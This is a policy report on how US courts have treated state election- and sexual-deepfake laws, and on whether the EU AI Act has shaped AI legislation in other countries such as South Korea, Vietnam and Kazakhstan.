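A law that restricts speech because of its topic or message must normally pass strict scrutiny. The state must show that it has a compelling interest, such as protecting an election, and that the law is narrowly tailored, meaning that no less restrictive measure would protect that interest. Laws on election deepfakes almost always face this test because they apply to speech about candidates and voting.

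A state that copies another state's definitions must still defend the restriction with evidence under this test, and it may have no legislative record to rely on. When California defended AB 2839, it could point to legislative findings that discussed real cases, including the Biden robocalls. Hawaii's record was thinner. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), a federal district judge in Hawaii noted that the legislative history did not show whether legislators had considered real examples or less restrictive alternatives.

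Opponents can also reuse their arguments. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, challenged the laws in California and Hawaii. The Hawaii ruling repeatedly cites the earlier California ruling, including its remark that a compulsory label on satire "would kill the joke".

### California's AB 2839 and AB 2655

On 17 September 2024, Governor Newsom signed AB 2839, which applied to people who distributed election deepfakes, and AB 2655, which applied to large online platforms. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued the same day. Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 two weeks later and struck it down in August 2025.

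In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found AB 2839 much too broad. The law punished speech that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and it let almost anyone who received a fake sue over it. It also covered fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one, which Mendez treated as viewpoint discrimination.

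Satire was a separate problem. AB 2839 allowed it only with a label, and the required text would have filled the whole screen on many videos. California argued that the law didn't cover obvious parody. But the state had earlier conceded that a voter could mistake the Harris video for a real one, and at the final hearing its lawyer would not say whether the law covered that video. Mendez cited this uncertainty in finding the law unconstitutionally vague.

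He suggested several narrower versions. A state could limit its law to false statements about when, where or how to vote, or to fakes that actually intimidate voters or interfere with voting. It could also allow only candidates who had suffered real harm to sue. Otherwise it could rely on fact-checking, public education and existing laws such as defamation.

California's expert argued that deepfakes spread too quickly, and stay in people's minds too long, for corrections to work. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to crowdsourced corrections already in wide use. Mendez found that California had not shown such alternatives would fail. His reasoning is weakest for a fake that appears the night before an election, when nobody has time to correct it and a defamation suit would come too late. But AB 2839 applied for at least four months, so California would have struggled to defend it on that basis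 alone.

AB 2655 failed for a different reason. It required large platforms to block some election deepfakes and label others. X and the video site Rumble challenged it under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from most liability for what their users post. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) holds that Section 230 preempts the California law, so Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated free speech. Better definitions or a satire exemption would not have changed the result, because Section 230 conflicted with the duty the law placed on platforms. Oregon and Vermont avoid this conflict by exempting online services for material that other people post.

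Both orders are narrower than some summaries suggest. The AB 2655 order stops the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble, and the AB 2839 order protects only Kohls, the Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff, Kelly Chang Rickert. Anyone else the state pursued could cite the same reasoning, but only in a new case. California appealed in September 2025. A decision on AB 2839 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, would bind federal courts in Arizona, Idaho, Montana, Nevada, Oregon and Washington. All six states have election deepfake laws.

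### Hawaii's Act 191

The Hawaii case matters more to other states because Act 191 used the common design, which bans deepfakes unless they are labeled. In January 2026 the court found that the act still failed strict scrutiny and was also too vague.

One of the plaintiffs, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI-generated picture of President Trump endorsing Governor Josh Green, a Democrat, for re-election. Act 191 would have required her to add a disclaimer in letters at least as large as any other text in the picture, and to cite any existing images she had edited to make it. She refused to add the disclaimer and said she would not post the picture, to avoid prosecution. The state replied that the law did not cover satire, but the Act contained no exemption for satire, and officials never promised not to enforce it against her.

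Act 191 covered much more than campaign advertising. It defined an "advertisement" as almost any communication for or against a candidate or ballot question, and the state's lawyer conceded that this included a private message to one person. Its test was whether someone had recklessly disregarded the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes. The judge thought speakers could not predict how officials would apply this test, and that officials could use it against views they disliked.

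Under Hawaii's Act 191, several groups could sue without showing that anyone had been harmed. The act's list of people who could seek an injunction closely follows Minnesota's 2023 law, down to "a candidate for nomination or election to a public office who is injured" or likely to be. Hawaii added the state's campaign spending commission and any organisation that represented voters likely to be deceived. The second addition counted against the state because it let many more people take a satirist to court.

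The two sides' experts disagreed about fact-checking but largely agreed that teaching voters to recognise deepfakes would help. The state's expert objected that this would take more resources than a ban. The judge answered that a state cannot restrict speech just because doing so takes fewer resources, and barred state officials from enforcing the Act at all.

In Vermont or Oregon, O'Brien could have claimed the satire exemption and posted her picture without a label. Vermont's law might not have covered the picture anyway, because a fake must either injure a candidate's reputation or give voters materially false information. Some voters would think less of Green for a Trump endorsement and others would think more of him. Mendez had seen the same difficulty in California's test of harm.

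### Minnesota's law survives, for now

Minnesota's 2023 ban on political deepfakes is still in force, but no appeals court has ruled that it is constitutional. Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued and asked for the ban to be suspended during the case. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, refused in February 2026 because she had waited 16 months after the law passed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court also accepted that she had the right to sue, as Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026) reports, so her challenge can continue.

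X also sued Minnesota. In July 2025 a judge put its constitutional claims on hold until the appeals court had dealt with the earlier case but let its Section 230 claim proceed, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). That claim later failed too. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X had no evidence it would ever distribute deepfakes to injure a candidate or influence an election, which the law requires for a violation. X therefore faced no real threat from the law and could not challenge it under Section 230.

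The same company won in California and lost in Minnesota because only Minnesota's law requires intent. California's AB 2655 required platforms to remove certain content, whatever their motives. A state that copies Minnesota's intent clause would be better protected against a suit from a platform, but not against one from someone like O'Brien, who openly wants to influence voters.

### What legislatures did after the rulings

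Several features that the courts criticised are still in force elsewhere. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain deepfakes even if they are labelled. Most other states require labels, and both courts applied strict scrutiny to label requirements for non-commercial political speech. Vermont's law still covers fakes that injure a candidate's reputation but not those that improve it. However, Vermont has dropped other features that the courts criticised. Its law exempts satire even if it is unlabelled, and lets only officials and the candidate shown in the fake sue.

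Vermont is also the clearest case of legislators having court rulings at hand while they worked on a bill. A legislative committee had a copy of Mendez's ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) in its file in January 2026, before the final vote. The bill's requirements of actual knowledge and materially false information both fit that ruling's criticisms, although FIRE had raised similar objections a year earlier.

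Maryland still passed its law after both the California and Hawaii decisions, and its ban applies all year, according to Axios. Maryland is in a different federal circuit, so neither ruling binds its courts. But a satirist there could challenge the law on much the same grounds, and the lack of a time window may make it harder to defend as narrowly tailored.

California and Hawaii have not passed revised versions of the laws that courts struck down. Another California bill on election deepfakes, AB 502, passed the Assembly in April 2025, but legislators set it aside in September, the month after the California rulings. Axios reports that the state is instead relying on its AI Transparency Act, which requires disclosures on AI-generated images on any subject. Newsom signed that act in September 2024, days after AB 2839, so it was not a response to the rulings. The rulings do not affect AB 2355,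 a law from the same month that requires political committees to label AI-generated advertisements.

In July 2026 Hawaii passed a new law prohibiting deepfakes in advertisements without the consent of the person shown, according to Axios. The law is based on consent and doesn't single out elections, which may help it in court. But officials would probably face the same objections as before if they applied it to a satirical political advertisement.

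### Sexual deepfakes: from Virginia to 46 states

Virginia passed one of the first laws on sexual deepfakes in 2019, with a short amendment. The state already punished people who maliciously shared nude or sexual images of someone to coerce, harass or intimidate. Legislators extended the offence to cover fakes made from a person's image, provided that the person was recognisable. Other states could do the same with little drafting, because most already had laws against sharing real intimate images.

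Many of those older laws were influenced by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit that helps victims of image-based abuse. Its model statute for real images makes it an offence to share a private sexual image without the consent of the person shown, whatever the sharer's motive. The organisation advises against requiring an intent to harass, since many people share such images for money or to impress friends. Virginia's law does require a harmful intent, so it differs from the model on the point the organisation considers most important.

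States now have several other model bills to choose from. Public Citizen, a progressive group, publishes one on intimate deepfakes. The toolkit from ALEC, a conservative group, has two, one on deepfakes of adults and one on deepfakes of children. Progressive and conservative groups rarely both recommend laws on other AI issues.

Adoption accelerated in 2025. Ballotpedia's mid-year report found that the number of states with laws on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 to 45 between January and July. Of the 64 deepfake laws that states enacted in those months, 42 dealt with sexual material. Some sexual deepfake laws cover only images of children, and others cover only images of adults. The mid-year report found that 33 states had covered both, but Ballotpedia's later page gives 18. States are unlikely to have repealed so many laws in six months, so probably either one figure is wrong or the two use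 different definitions.

### How party control relates to enactment

Ballotpedia sorts all deepfake laws, including those on elections, by whether one party controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers (a trifecta).

| Control of the state | Laws enacted, 2019 to 10 July 2025 | Laws enacted, 2025 to 10 July | Share of bills before legislatures in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican trifecta | 80 (46%) | 37 (58%) | 38% |
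| Democratic trifecta | 69 (40%) | 15 (23%) | 43% |
| Divided | 25 (14%) | 12 (19%) | 20% |

Over the whole period, Republican and Democratic states enacted similar numbers of laws. In 2025 Republican states enacted more, although legislators in Democratic states had more bills before them. Part of the gap arises because Republicans held trifectas in 23 states that year and Democrats in 15. The cut-off date probably matters as well, because several Democratic states still had time to act. California's legislature sits until September, and those of Massachusetts and New Jersey meet for most of the year.

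Sponsorship shows broader agreement between the parties. Of the 174 laws, 83 had sponsors from both parties, 47 had only Democratic sponsors and 34 had only Republican ones. Governors had vetoed only seven deepfake bills since 2019. The totals don't show whether either party prefers election laws or sexual-image laws, because Ballotpedia's breakdown by party control combines the two.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

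Congress followed the states on this subject without displacing their laws. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025, after the Senate passed it unanimously and the House passed it 409 to 2. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person online without consent. The maximum prison sentence is two years when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child.

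The Act covers both real images and "digital forgeries", which it defines as fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic image. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the image is not a matter of public interest and that publishing it caused harm or was meant to. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative had long preferred "digital forgery" to "deepfake". The shared term suggests that the group influenced the debate, but doesn't show who drafted the clause.

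Covered platforms have a separate duty to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and to make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. The criminal offence applied as soon as Trump signed the Act, but platforms had until May 2026 to set up their removal process. Axios gives the May 2026 date for the whole law.

A state that imposed a similar duty could face the Section 230 argument that defeated AB 2655. Congress can avoid that argument because one federal law can limit another, but the removal rule could still be challenged under the First Amendment. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative supported the new crime but objected to the removal process. It warned that people could send false complaints to get lawful material taken down and that platforms would have little reason to check them.

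Other countries have passed comparable laws, though similar aims don't show that they borrowed American wording. England and Wales made it an offence in 2024 to share an image that "shows or appears to show" someone in an intimate state without consent. Australia passed a federal law on sexual deepfakes the same year. South Korea went further by punishing people who knowingly possess or watch sexual deepfakes. Each country added its rule to its own criminal law, as Virginia had done.

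### Why these laws meet fewer constitutional defeats

A sexual deepfake, such as a fake nude of a classmate, harms the person it depicts no matter who sees it. The harm from an election deepfake depends on how voters react, and judges in California and Hawaii could not tell in advance whether a fake would hurt or help a candidate. A candidate can also answer a false quotation with a true one, but proving that a sexual image is fake does little to undo the humiliation or stop people from sharing it.

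Courts had already accepted much of this reasoning for real images. By 2022 the highest courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana had upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent, in some cases under strict scrutiny. Because of those rulings, legislators had a legally safer text to amend than any available for elections.

The older laws are an incomplete precedent for fakes. They protect private information, and a fabricated image doesn't reveal a real person's body, so states have to rely more on harm to dignity and reputation. Even laws on child sexual abuse material have limits. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down parts of a federal law that covered computer-generated images, including images made without any real child, and Congress later passed a narrower version.

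The sexual-image laws' better record in court may also reflect who is willing to challenge them. Satirists and free-speech groups sued over the election laws before anyone had tried to punish the plaintiffs under them. Few people want to tell a court that they plan to distribute fake nudes of someone, so many of the sexual-image laws have never been seriously tested.

Deepfake laws met a larger opponent when a state regulated the software itself. In May 2026, Minnesota banned AI "nudification" tools, which turn pictures of clothed people into nude ones. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. It asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota for an emergency order (*X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, 2026), but the court refused.

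In September, the judge again refused to block the ban, reasoning that a company facing irreparable harm would have sued sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). As with Minnesota's election law, the challenger's request failed because of delay, so the ruling doesn't establish that the ban is constitutional. The ban does have unusually strong political support, and legislators passed it by a combined 197 votes to 1.

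## The EU AI Act as a model for other countries

Weeks after Minnesota banned AI "nudification" tools, the European Union did the same by amending its AI Act. The EU published the original Act in July 2024 as the first comprehensive law on AI. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and, from December 2026, nudification tools. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs or scores borrowers, must meet detailed requirements. The Act mainly requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and it sets no requirements for most other systems. After ChatGPT's release, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models.

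EU officials hoped that other governments would adopt laws like the AI Act. A few American legislators borrowed from it, including those who wrote Colorado's first AI law. Several other countries have taken its general approach, but most have chosen lighter duties or much smaller fines.

### Two kinds of Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect". The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and de jure when other countries pass similar laws. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had both effects. Many websites around the world now ask for consent to cookies as the EU requires, and many countries have passed similar privacy laws, according to Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*.

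The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because a company that already follows EU rules everywhere has a reason to oppose conflicting rules at home and accept matching ones.

Both differ from cases where EU law applies abroad, which Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* lists as a separate effect. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output used there. A Japanese company that follows the Act for its French customers is therefore obeying a law that binds it. The de facto effect begins only if the company also voluntarily gives customers in Japan the same protections.

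### Conditions for a de facto effect

In AI, the EU clearly meets two of the five conditions in Bradford's theory, a large market and strict rules. Few global companies would give up its roughly 450 million consumers. Its AI rules are also stricter than most others; otherwise, companies would have nothing to change elsewhere.

The EU's regulatory capacity, its ability to write and enforce workable rules, is less certain. The Act relies on technical standards to explain what compliance means, and the European bodies writing them have missed two deadlines. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) had expected the EU to have plenty of regulatory capacity.

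The rules must also target something that can't be moved to escape them. Europe's consumers fit this description better than a bank's trading desk, which the bank might relocate. The AI Act meets this condition in one sense, because it applies based on where people use a system, not where its developer is headquartered. Siegmann and Anderljung also ask how customers would react if compliance made AI products more expensive or less useful. If many stopped buying, the EU market would shrink, and companies would have more reason to leave it or to sell a non-compliant version elsewhere.

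The last condition, that products are costly to split by region, is the most disputed for AI. Some requirements affect basic choices made early in development, such as which data to use, so a company that wanted a separate version for the EU might have to build and maintain two systems. Brookings gives the example of LinkedIn, where a European version would be hard to separate because the recommendation algorithms learn from a single worldwide network of users.

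Other AI products are much easier to split into EU and non-EU versions. Brookings describes a company that builds hiring software for different clients and already makes separate models for different jobs and languages. It could meet the Act's logging duty everywhere at little extra cost, because it would need to build the logging tool only once. The Act also requires checks on training data and human oversight, which would cost money for each model, so the company might do those things only in the EU.

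Crum (2025) argues in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that companies can offer different versions of most AI products in different markets. AI applications lack the network effects of a social media platform, and users can often replace one model with another. Developers also adapt AI to particular devices, such as cars and medical equipment, and can vary this by market. The argument is stronger for applications than for the large models underneath them, which are expensive to train and shared by many applications.

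### How EU rules enter foreign law

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways in which the EU can influence foreign legislation:

- Another government may use the EU's law as a blueprint because it thinks the law is good and shares its aims.
- The EU may promote its approach in international negotiations.
- Companies that already follow EU rules may make similar laws cheaper to adopt.
- The EU may offer trade benefits or other rewards to countries that adopt its rules.

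Rewards were especially important in spreading EU privacy law. Under the GDPR, the European Commission decides whether another country's privacy law is good enough for personal data to flow there freely. A government that wants this approval has a strong reason to copy EU rules. The AI Act has no equivalent, so a country gains no general right to sell AI in the EU by passing a similar law. Its exporters would still have to comply with the Act.

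### The 2022 forecasts

In 2022, when the Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of it. Brookings, writing the same year, expected a more limited effect that would vary greatly between types of AI.

| Subject | Siegmann and Anderljung | Brookings | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices and other regulated products (de facto) | Likely for medical devices | Strong effect, though foreign companies and governments would help shape the standards | Rules start in August 2028 |
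| Hiring and worker management (de facto) | Likely for some worker-management systems | Strong on international platforms, weaker for local software | Rules start in December 2027 |
| Credit scoring (de facto) | Less likely, because markets are regional | Weaker for local systems | Rules start in December 2027 |
| Telling people that a chatbot is AI (de facto) | Modest chance | Likely on most websites, less so in phone apps | EU rule in force since August 2026; several US states have their own |
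| Foreign legislation (de jure) | Likely for parts of the Act, and more likely in China than in the US | Some influence, but no single global standard | A few similar laws, and borrowed clauses in some US states |

Forecasts about whether companies will voluntarily apply the Act's high-risk rules outside the EU remain largely untested, because those rules have not yet taken effect. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that high-risk systems made up only 5–15% of the EU's AI market, so even if companies widely applied the rules abroad, most AI products would remain unchanged.

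Chatbot notices seem to support Brookings, but a company may show a notice worldwide because of EU, California or New York law, or because a notice costs almost nothing. To attribute it to the EU, researchers would need to know when and why the company added it.

Neither China nor the US Congress has copied the EU AI Act. China has regulated particular uses, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI, instead of passing one comprehensive law. In the US, legislators in Virginia, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana used parts of the Act's text.

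### What companies say about the Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation published data in 2026 that could indicate an early de facto effect. It worked with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, to collect public disclosures and survey responses from almost 3,000 companies. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47% of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU, though this percentage represents a small number of companies.

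| Group | Share of the previous group | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | – | 2,973 |
| Have a formal AI governance framework | 13% | 386 |
| Cite the EU AI Act in it | 53% | 205 |
| Have headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |

The last group is about 3% of the full sample. About 34 of its companies (35%) are American, and just over half of those are in information technology. The foundation describes the effect as "not yet broad-based" and concentrated where companies have the strongest market reasons to follow the Act.

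The 47% figure also doesn't show how often foreign companies cite the Act, because that depends on how many of them are in the sample. Suppose 800 of 1,000 companies were from outside the EU, and 100 companies cited the Act. If 47 of those 100 were foreign, location would matter a great deal, since about 6% of foreign companies would cite the Act, compared with more than 26% of EU companies.

Hajdari explains that the Act binds foreign companies whose AI people use in the EU. He also writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but the location of their headquarters isn't enough to show this. Many of the American technology companies in the data probably have European customers, so some of the mentions may only show that companies know which laws apply to them.

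A company's mention of the Act proves only that someone there considered it worth citing. Showing that the company changed a product, and made the same change for customers outside the EU, would require comparing the product's European and non-European versions before and after the rules took effect. Timing also matters, because companies expected the high-risk rules to apply from August 2026 and may have been preparing for a deadline that the EU has since moved.

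Other results from the same project suggest that company policies often go no further than general commitments. Only 12.4% of companies have a policy requiring a human to review individual AI decisions, and 72% conduct no AI impact assessments, according to Thomson Reuters. Foreign companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight, but they may already have been unusually careful, so the Act may not be the reason.

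Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have made more specific commitments by aligning themselves with parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Hajdari. But Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that some companies published only a paragraph or two about their training data when the Act required a proper summary. A company's statement that it follows the Act is therefore weak evidence of what it does, even in Europe.

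Companies can also respond by offering different versions of their products in different regions. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article, notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU rules on online platforms by changing only their European services. It still predicts that the AI Act will spread further because its fines are larger and running separate AI governance systems is inefficient. That may be true of internal procedures, such as keeping a list of AI systems, but it is less convincing for costly safeguards that a company can switch on for one region.

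### Five foreign texts compared with the Act

Similar laws abroad provide better evidence of a de jure effect, though none of the five texts below reproduces the whole Act.

| Text | Risk classes | Prohibited uses | Main duties | Largest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Four levels, plus rules for general-purpose models | Nine practices | Risk management, records, human oversight and conformity assessment for high-risk systems | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Partly in force; fully from August 2028 |
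| South Korea | "High-impact" AI, plus rules for generative and very powerful AI | No list of banned uses | Notices, risk reviews and safety measures; outside certification is optional | ₩30 million (about €21,000) | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year |
| Brazil, bill 2338 | Excessive, high and lower risk | Uses with excessive risk | Impact assessments for high-risk systems, and rights for people affected | R$50 million per violation, or 2% of turnover in Brazil | Passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the lower house |
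| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | "High-impact" systems | A few criminal offences, but no EU-style list | Assess and reduce risks, keep records and publish descriptions | C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue | Died in January 2025 |
| Vietnam | High, medium and low | A list of prohibited acts | Providers classify their systems; high-risk ones need a conformity assessment | Left mainly to government decrees | In force since 1 March 2026, with more time for existing systems |
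| Kazakhstan | High, medium and low | A list close to the EU's | Risk management, notices and labels | Fixed fines, with no share of turnover | In force since January 2026 |

Kazakhstan's prohibitions are among the closest to the EU's. They cover manipulation, social scoring and some uses of biometric data. The Kazakh law also restricts emotion recognition without consent, while the EU bans it only in workplaces and education. But Kazakhstan did not adopt the EU's very large fines, which are much of the reason companies take the Act seriously.

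Vietnam's law uses risk classes and conformity assessments, as the EU's does. An earlier draft also had a class for unacceptable risk, but the final law replaced it with a separate list of prohibited acts. Existing systems have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance. This grace period delays the duties themselves, unlike Korea's, which delays only the penalties.

Canada's bill came closest to the EU on fines, but it left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, so Parliament would have passed the law without knowing exactly what it covered. The government proposed classes of high-impact systems in 2023, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, wrote around 2025 that Canada and Brazil were closer to the EU's model than any other major economies, but this no longer applies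 to Canada. CEPA also reports that industry pressure weakened some of Brazil's high-risk rules.

CEPA mentions two other countries close to the EU model, Peru and Norway. Peru has two AI laws that resemble the EU's approach, though analysts doubt that it can supervise companies effectively. Norway is adding the Act itself to its national law, more because of economic integration than a free choice between models, since it takes part in the EU's single market without being a member.

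### South Korea's selective borrowing

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, months after the EU published its own law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) describes the Korean classification as simpler than the EU's. Most duties in the Korean law concern high-impact AI. It also sets transparency rules for generative AI, but it doesn't divide all AI systems into four levels as the EU law does.

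Korea's law also assigns duties differently from the EU's. The EU distinguishes between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. Korea distinguishes between businesses that develop and provide AI and businesses that provide products or services using it. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an EU provider or deployer could belong to either Korean group.

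This difference can decide whether a law covers a bank. Suppose a Korean bank builds AI software to assess loan applications and uses it only internally. Lawyer Kang Ji-won warned in November 2026 that the bank could argue that it doesn't "provide" AI and so has no duty to tell applicants about it (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang said the law should rule out this argument, but did not say the argument was correct. The EU's definition of a deployer avoids the problem because it covers an organisation that uses AI in its own work.

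Korean lawyers also have to work out how much software must influence a person's decision before the law applies, a question that divided American legislators. Kang wants clearer criteria for this, and for whether high-impact AI includes insurance pricing and personnel decisions other than hiring. Korea borrowed the idea of regulating important uses more strictly, but it still has to decide which uses qualify.

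The EU could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million, or 3% of turnover, for breaching the high-risk rules. The largest Korean fine would be about €21,000. CEPA describes the Korean law as a lighter approach that also offers tax breaks and research funds. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min calls the framework "largely an empty shell" and expects the country's privacy law to matter more.

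Korea has since changed the law to suit its own industrial policy. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 direct public bodies to consider AI products first when buying (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). In November the national AI strategy committee decided to amend this and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, 2026).

### Why text comparison is harder across languages

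The software that detects copying between US states compares words and characters, so it can't directly match a Korean sentence with an English one. Researchers can compare translations, but then the translator's choices affect the score. Even the title of Korea's law is translated in different ways. The translation from CSET at Georgetown University is titled *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* and includes a note that "framework act" is not the most literal translation. Many other English sources call the law the "AI Basic Act".

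Sentence embeddings can be used to compare meaning across languages, but as with American bills, it is hard to tell from the results whether similar provisions reflect copying or agreement. The Future of Privacy Forum instead compared the Korean and European laws topic by topic. This comparison shows where the duties differ but does not measure how much text the Korean drafters took from the EU.

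An unusual sequence of clauses, like Virginia's four exemptions, would be better evidence of copying. Drafting records would be better still, because they could show whether officials worked from a translation of the EU AI Act.

### International model laws and American texts abroad

Some interparliamentary bodies write model laws for their members. The assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, adopted one on AI technologies in April 2025. Kazakhstan, a CIS member, passed its own AI law that November, but its legislators may not have used the CIS text. They were already working on a bill when the assembly adopted its model, and several of their prohibitions resemble the EU's.

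The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament (Parlatino) also writes model laws, which national legislatures can ignore. These have less force than EU rules because Parlatino, unlike the EU, doesn't control access to a market. CEPA links Peru's laws and Brazil's bill to the European approach and doesn't mention a regional model.

There is also little evidence that American state laws have become models abroad. China's internet regulator proposed in December 2025 that human-like chatbots remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. New York and California had already required reminders every three hours. The Chinese proposal could have drawn on those laws, but China also had its own precedent in its long-standing limits on the time children spend on video games.

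The EU's ban on nudification tools is similar to Minnesota's, but EU negotiators had provisionally agreed on it by 7 May 2026, the same month Minnesota passed its own. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* connects the European ban to the scandal over sexual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. A simpler explanation than copying is that legislators reacted to the same events.

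### Is the Act a good model?

CEPA finds that few countries have copied the EU AI Act and suggests three reasons. The Act is complicated because it combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes. The EU also acted before international bodies had agreed on their own approaches. Finally, the Act imposes large costs on companies before they can sell a high-risk product, while Britain and Japan rely more on guidance and on supervision after release. These reasons are plausible, but CEPA looks mainly at whole national laws, so it would miss a state that copied four exemptions or a definition of general-purpose AI.

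*Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also concludes that the effect is "not as apparent as before", when the EU was regulating online shopping and social media. Crum goes further, questioning whether the EU should be seen as the world's rule-setter at all. In Crum's account, governments are experimenting under great uncertainty, and they watch each other and copy what seems useful while keeping their own priorities. The Act suits this process because it leaves many details to later standards and codes, which foreign companies and experts help to write.

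South Korea fits Crum's account well because it adopted the EU's idea of stricter rules for important uses but rejected its bans and large fines. The evidence that the EU learns from other countries is weaker. It changed its law in 2026 mainly because its own standards were late, not because a foreign law had worked better. Crum's article is a forecast based on the market and the text of the Act, so it can't show how regulators will behave.

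According to Crum's summary, Marco Almada and Anca Radu accept that the Act could become a global standard but think it would spread a poor way of protecting fundamental rights. The Act follows the model of product-safety law, in which a company checks its product against requirements before selling it. That works fairly well for a lift, because engineers can agree on how much weight it must hold. It is harder to test in advance whether hiring software will treat every applicant fairly, because this also depends on the employer and on who applies.

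For most high-risk uses, the provider can certify its own compliance, as Workday wanted to do under its American draft. Supervisors can intervene later, and the EU has separate laws on discrimination and privacy. A country that copied only the AI Act would not get those laws. Almada and Radu's concern therefore applies most where courts and regulators are weak.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, calls the EU's influence on poorer countries "regulatory imperialism" in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*. It argues that these countries adopt EU rules to keep access to trade, though they had no say in writing them and often lack the staff to apply them. India and Kenya, for example, passed privacy laws similar to the GDPR but did not receive the EU's approval for free data flows.

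The point about capacity also applies to AI. A country that copies conformity assessments needs people who can carry them out, and a small local company may find the paperwork harder to afford than Google does. But most of ITIF's evidence concerns privacy, and the AI Act has no system for approving foreign laws, so the EU has less power to pressure governments into copying it.

Some of the economic evidence is weak even for privacy. ITIF cites a 9.1% fall in South Africa's output linked to data restrictions between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR took effect only in May 2018, so copying it can't explain losses during most of that period. ITIF also says little about what people lose if a country has no rules. For example, a loan applicant may be unable to find out why software rejected them.

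### The EU postpones its own rules

The European Parliament approved changes to the Act on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The member states' governments gave final approval on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The changes postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems but add a ban on nudification tools.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
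|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Late standards were one of the main reasons. The Commission asked two European standards bodies in 2023 to explain in technical terms how companies could meet the high-risk requirements. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without the standards, it has to interpret broad requirements itself.

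The delay shows that the Act's text is only part of the model. If a country copies the requirement that a system be accurate and robust before Europe has finished the standard for meeting it, that country will have to write its own standard, wait for Europe's, or leave companies to guess how to comply.

The Act's substance has changed less. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) says the amendment keeps the main provisions and the risk-based approach. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees that little has changed but considers this a missed opportunity. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only gained more time. Legislators abroad who want strict rules can still copy nearly the same text, but their opponents can now point out that the EU was not ready to apply it.

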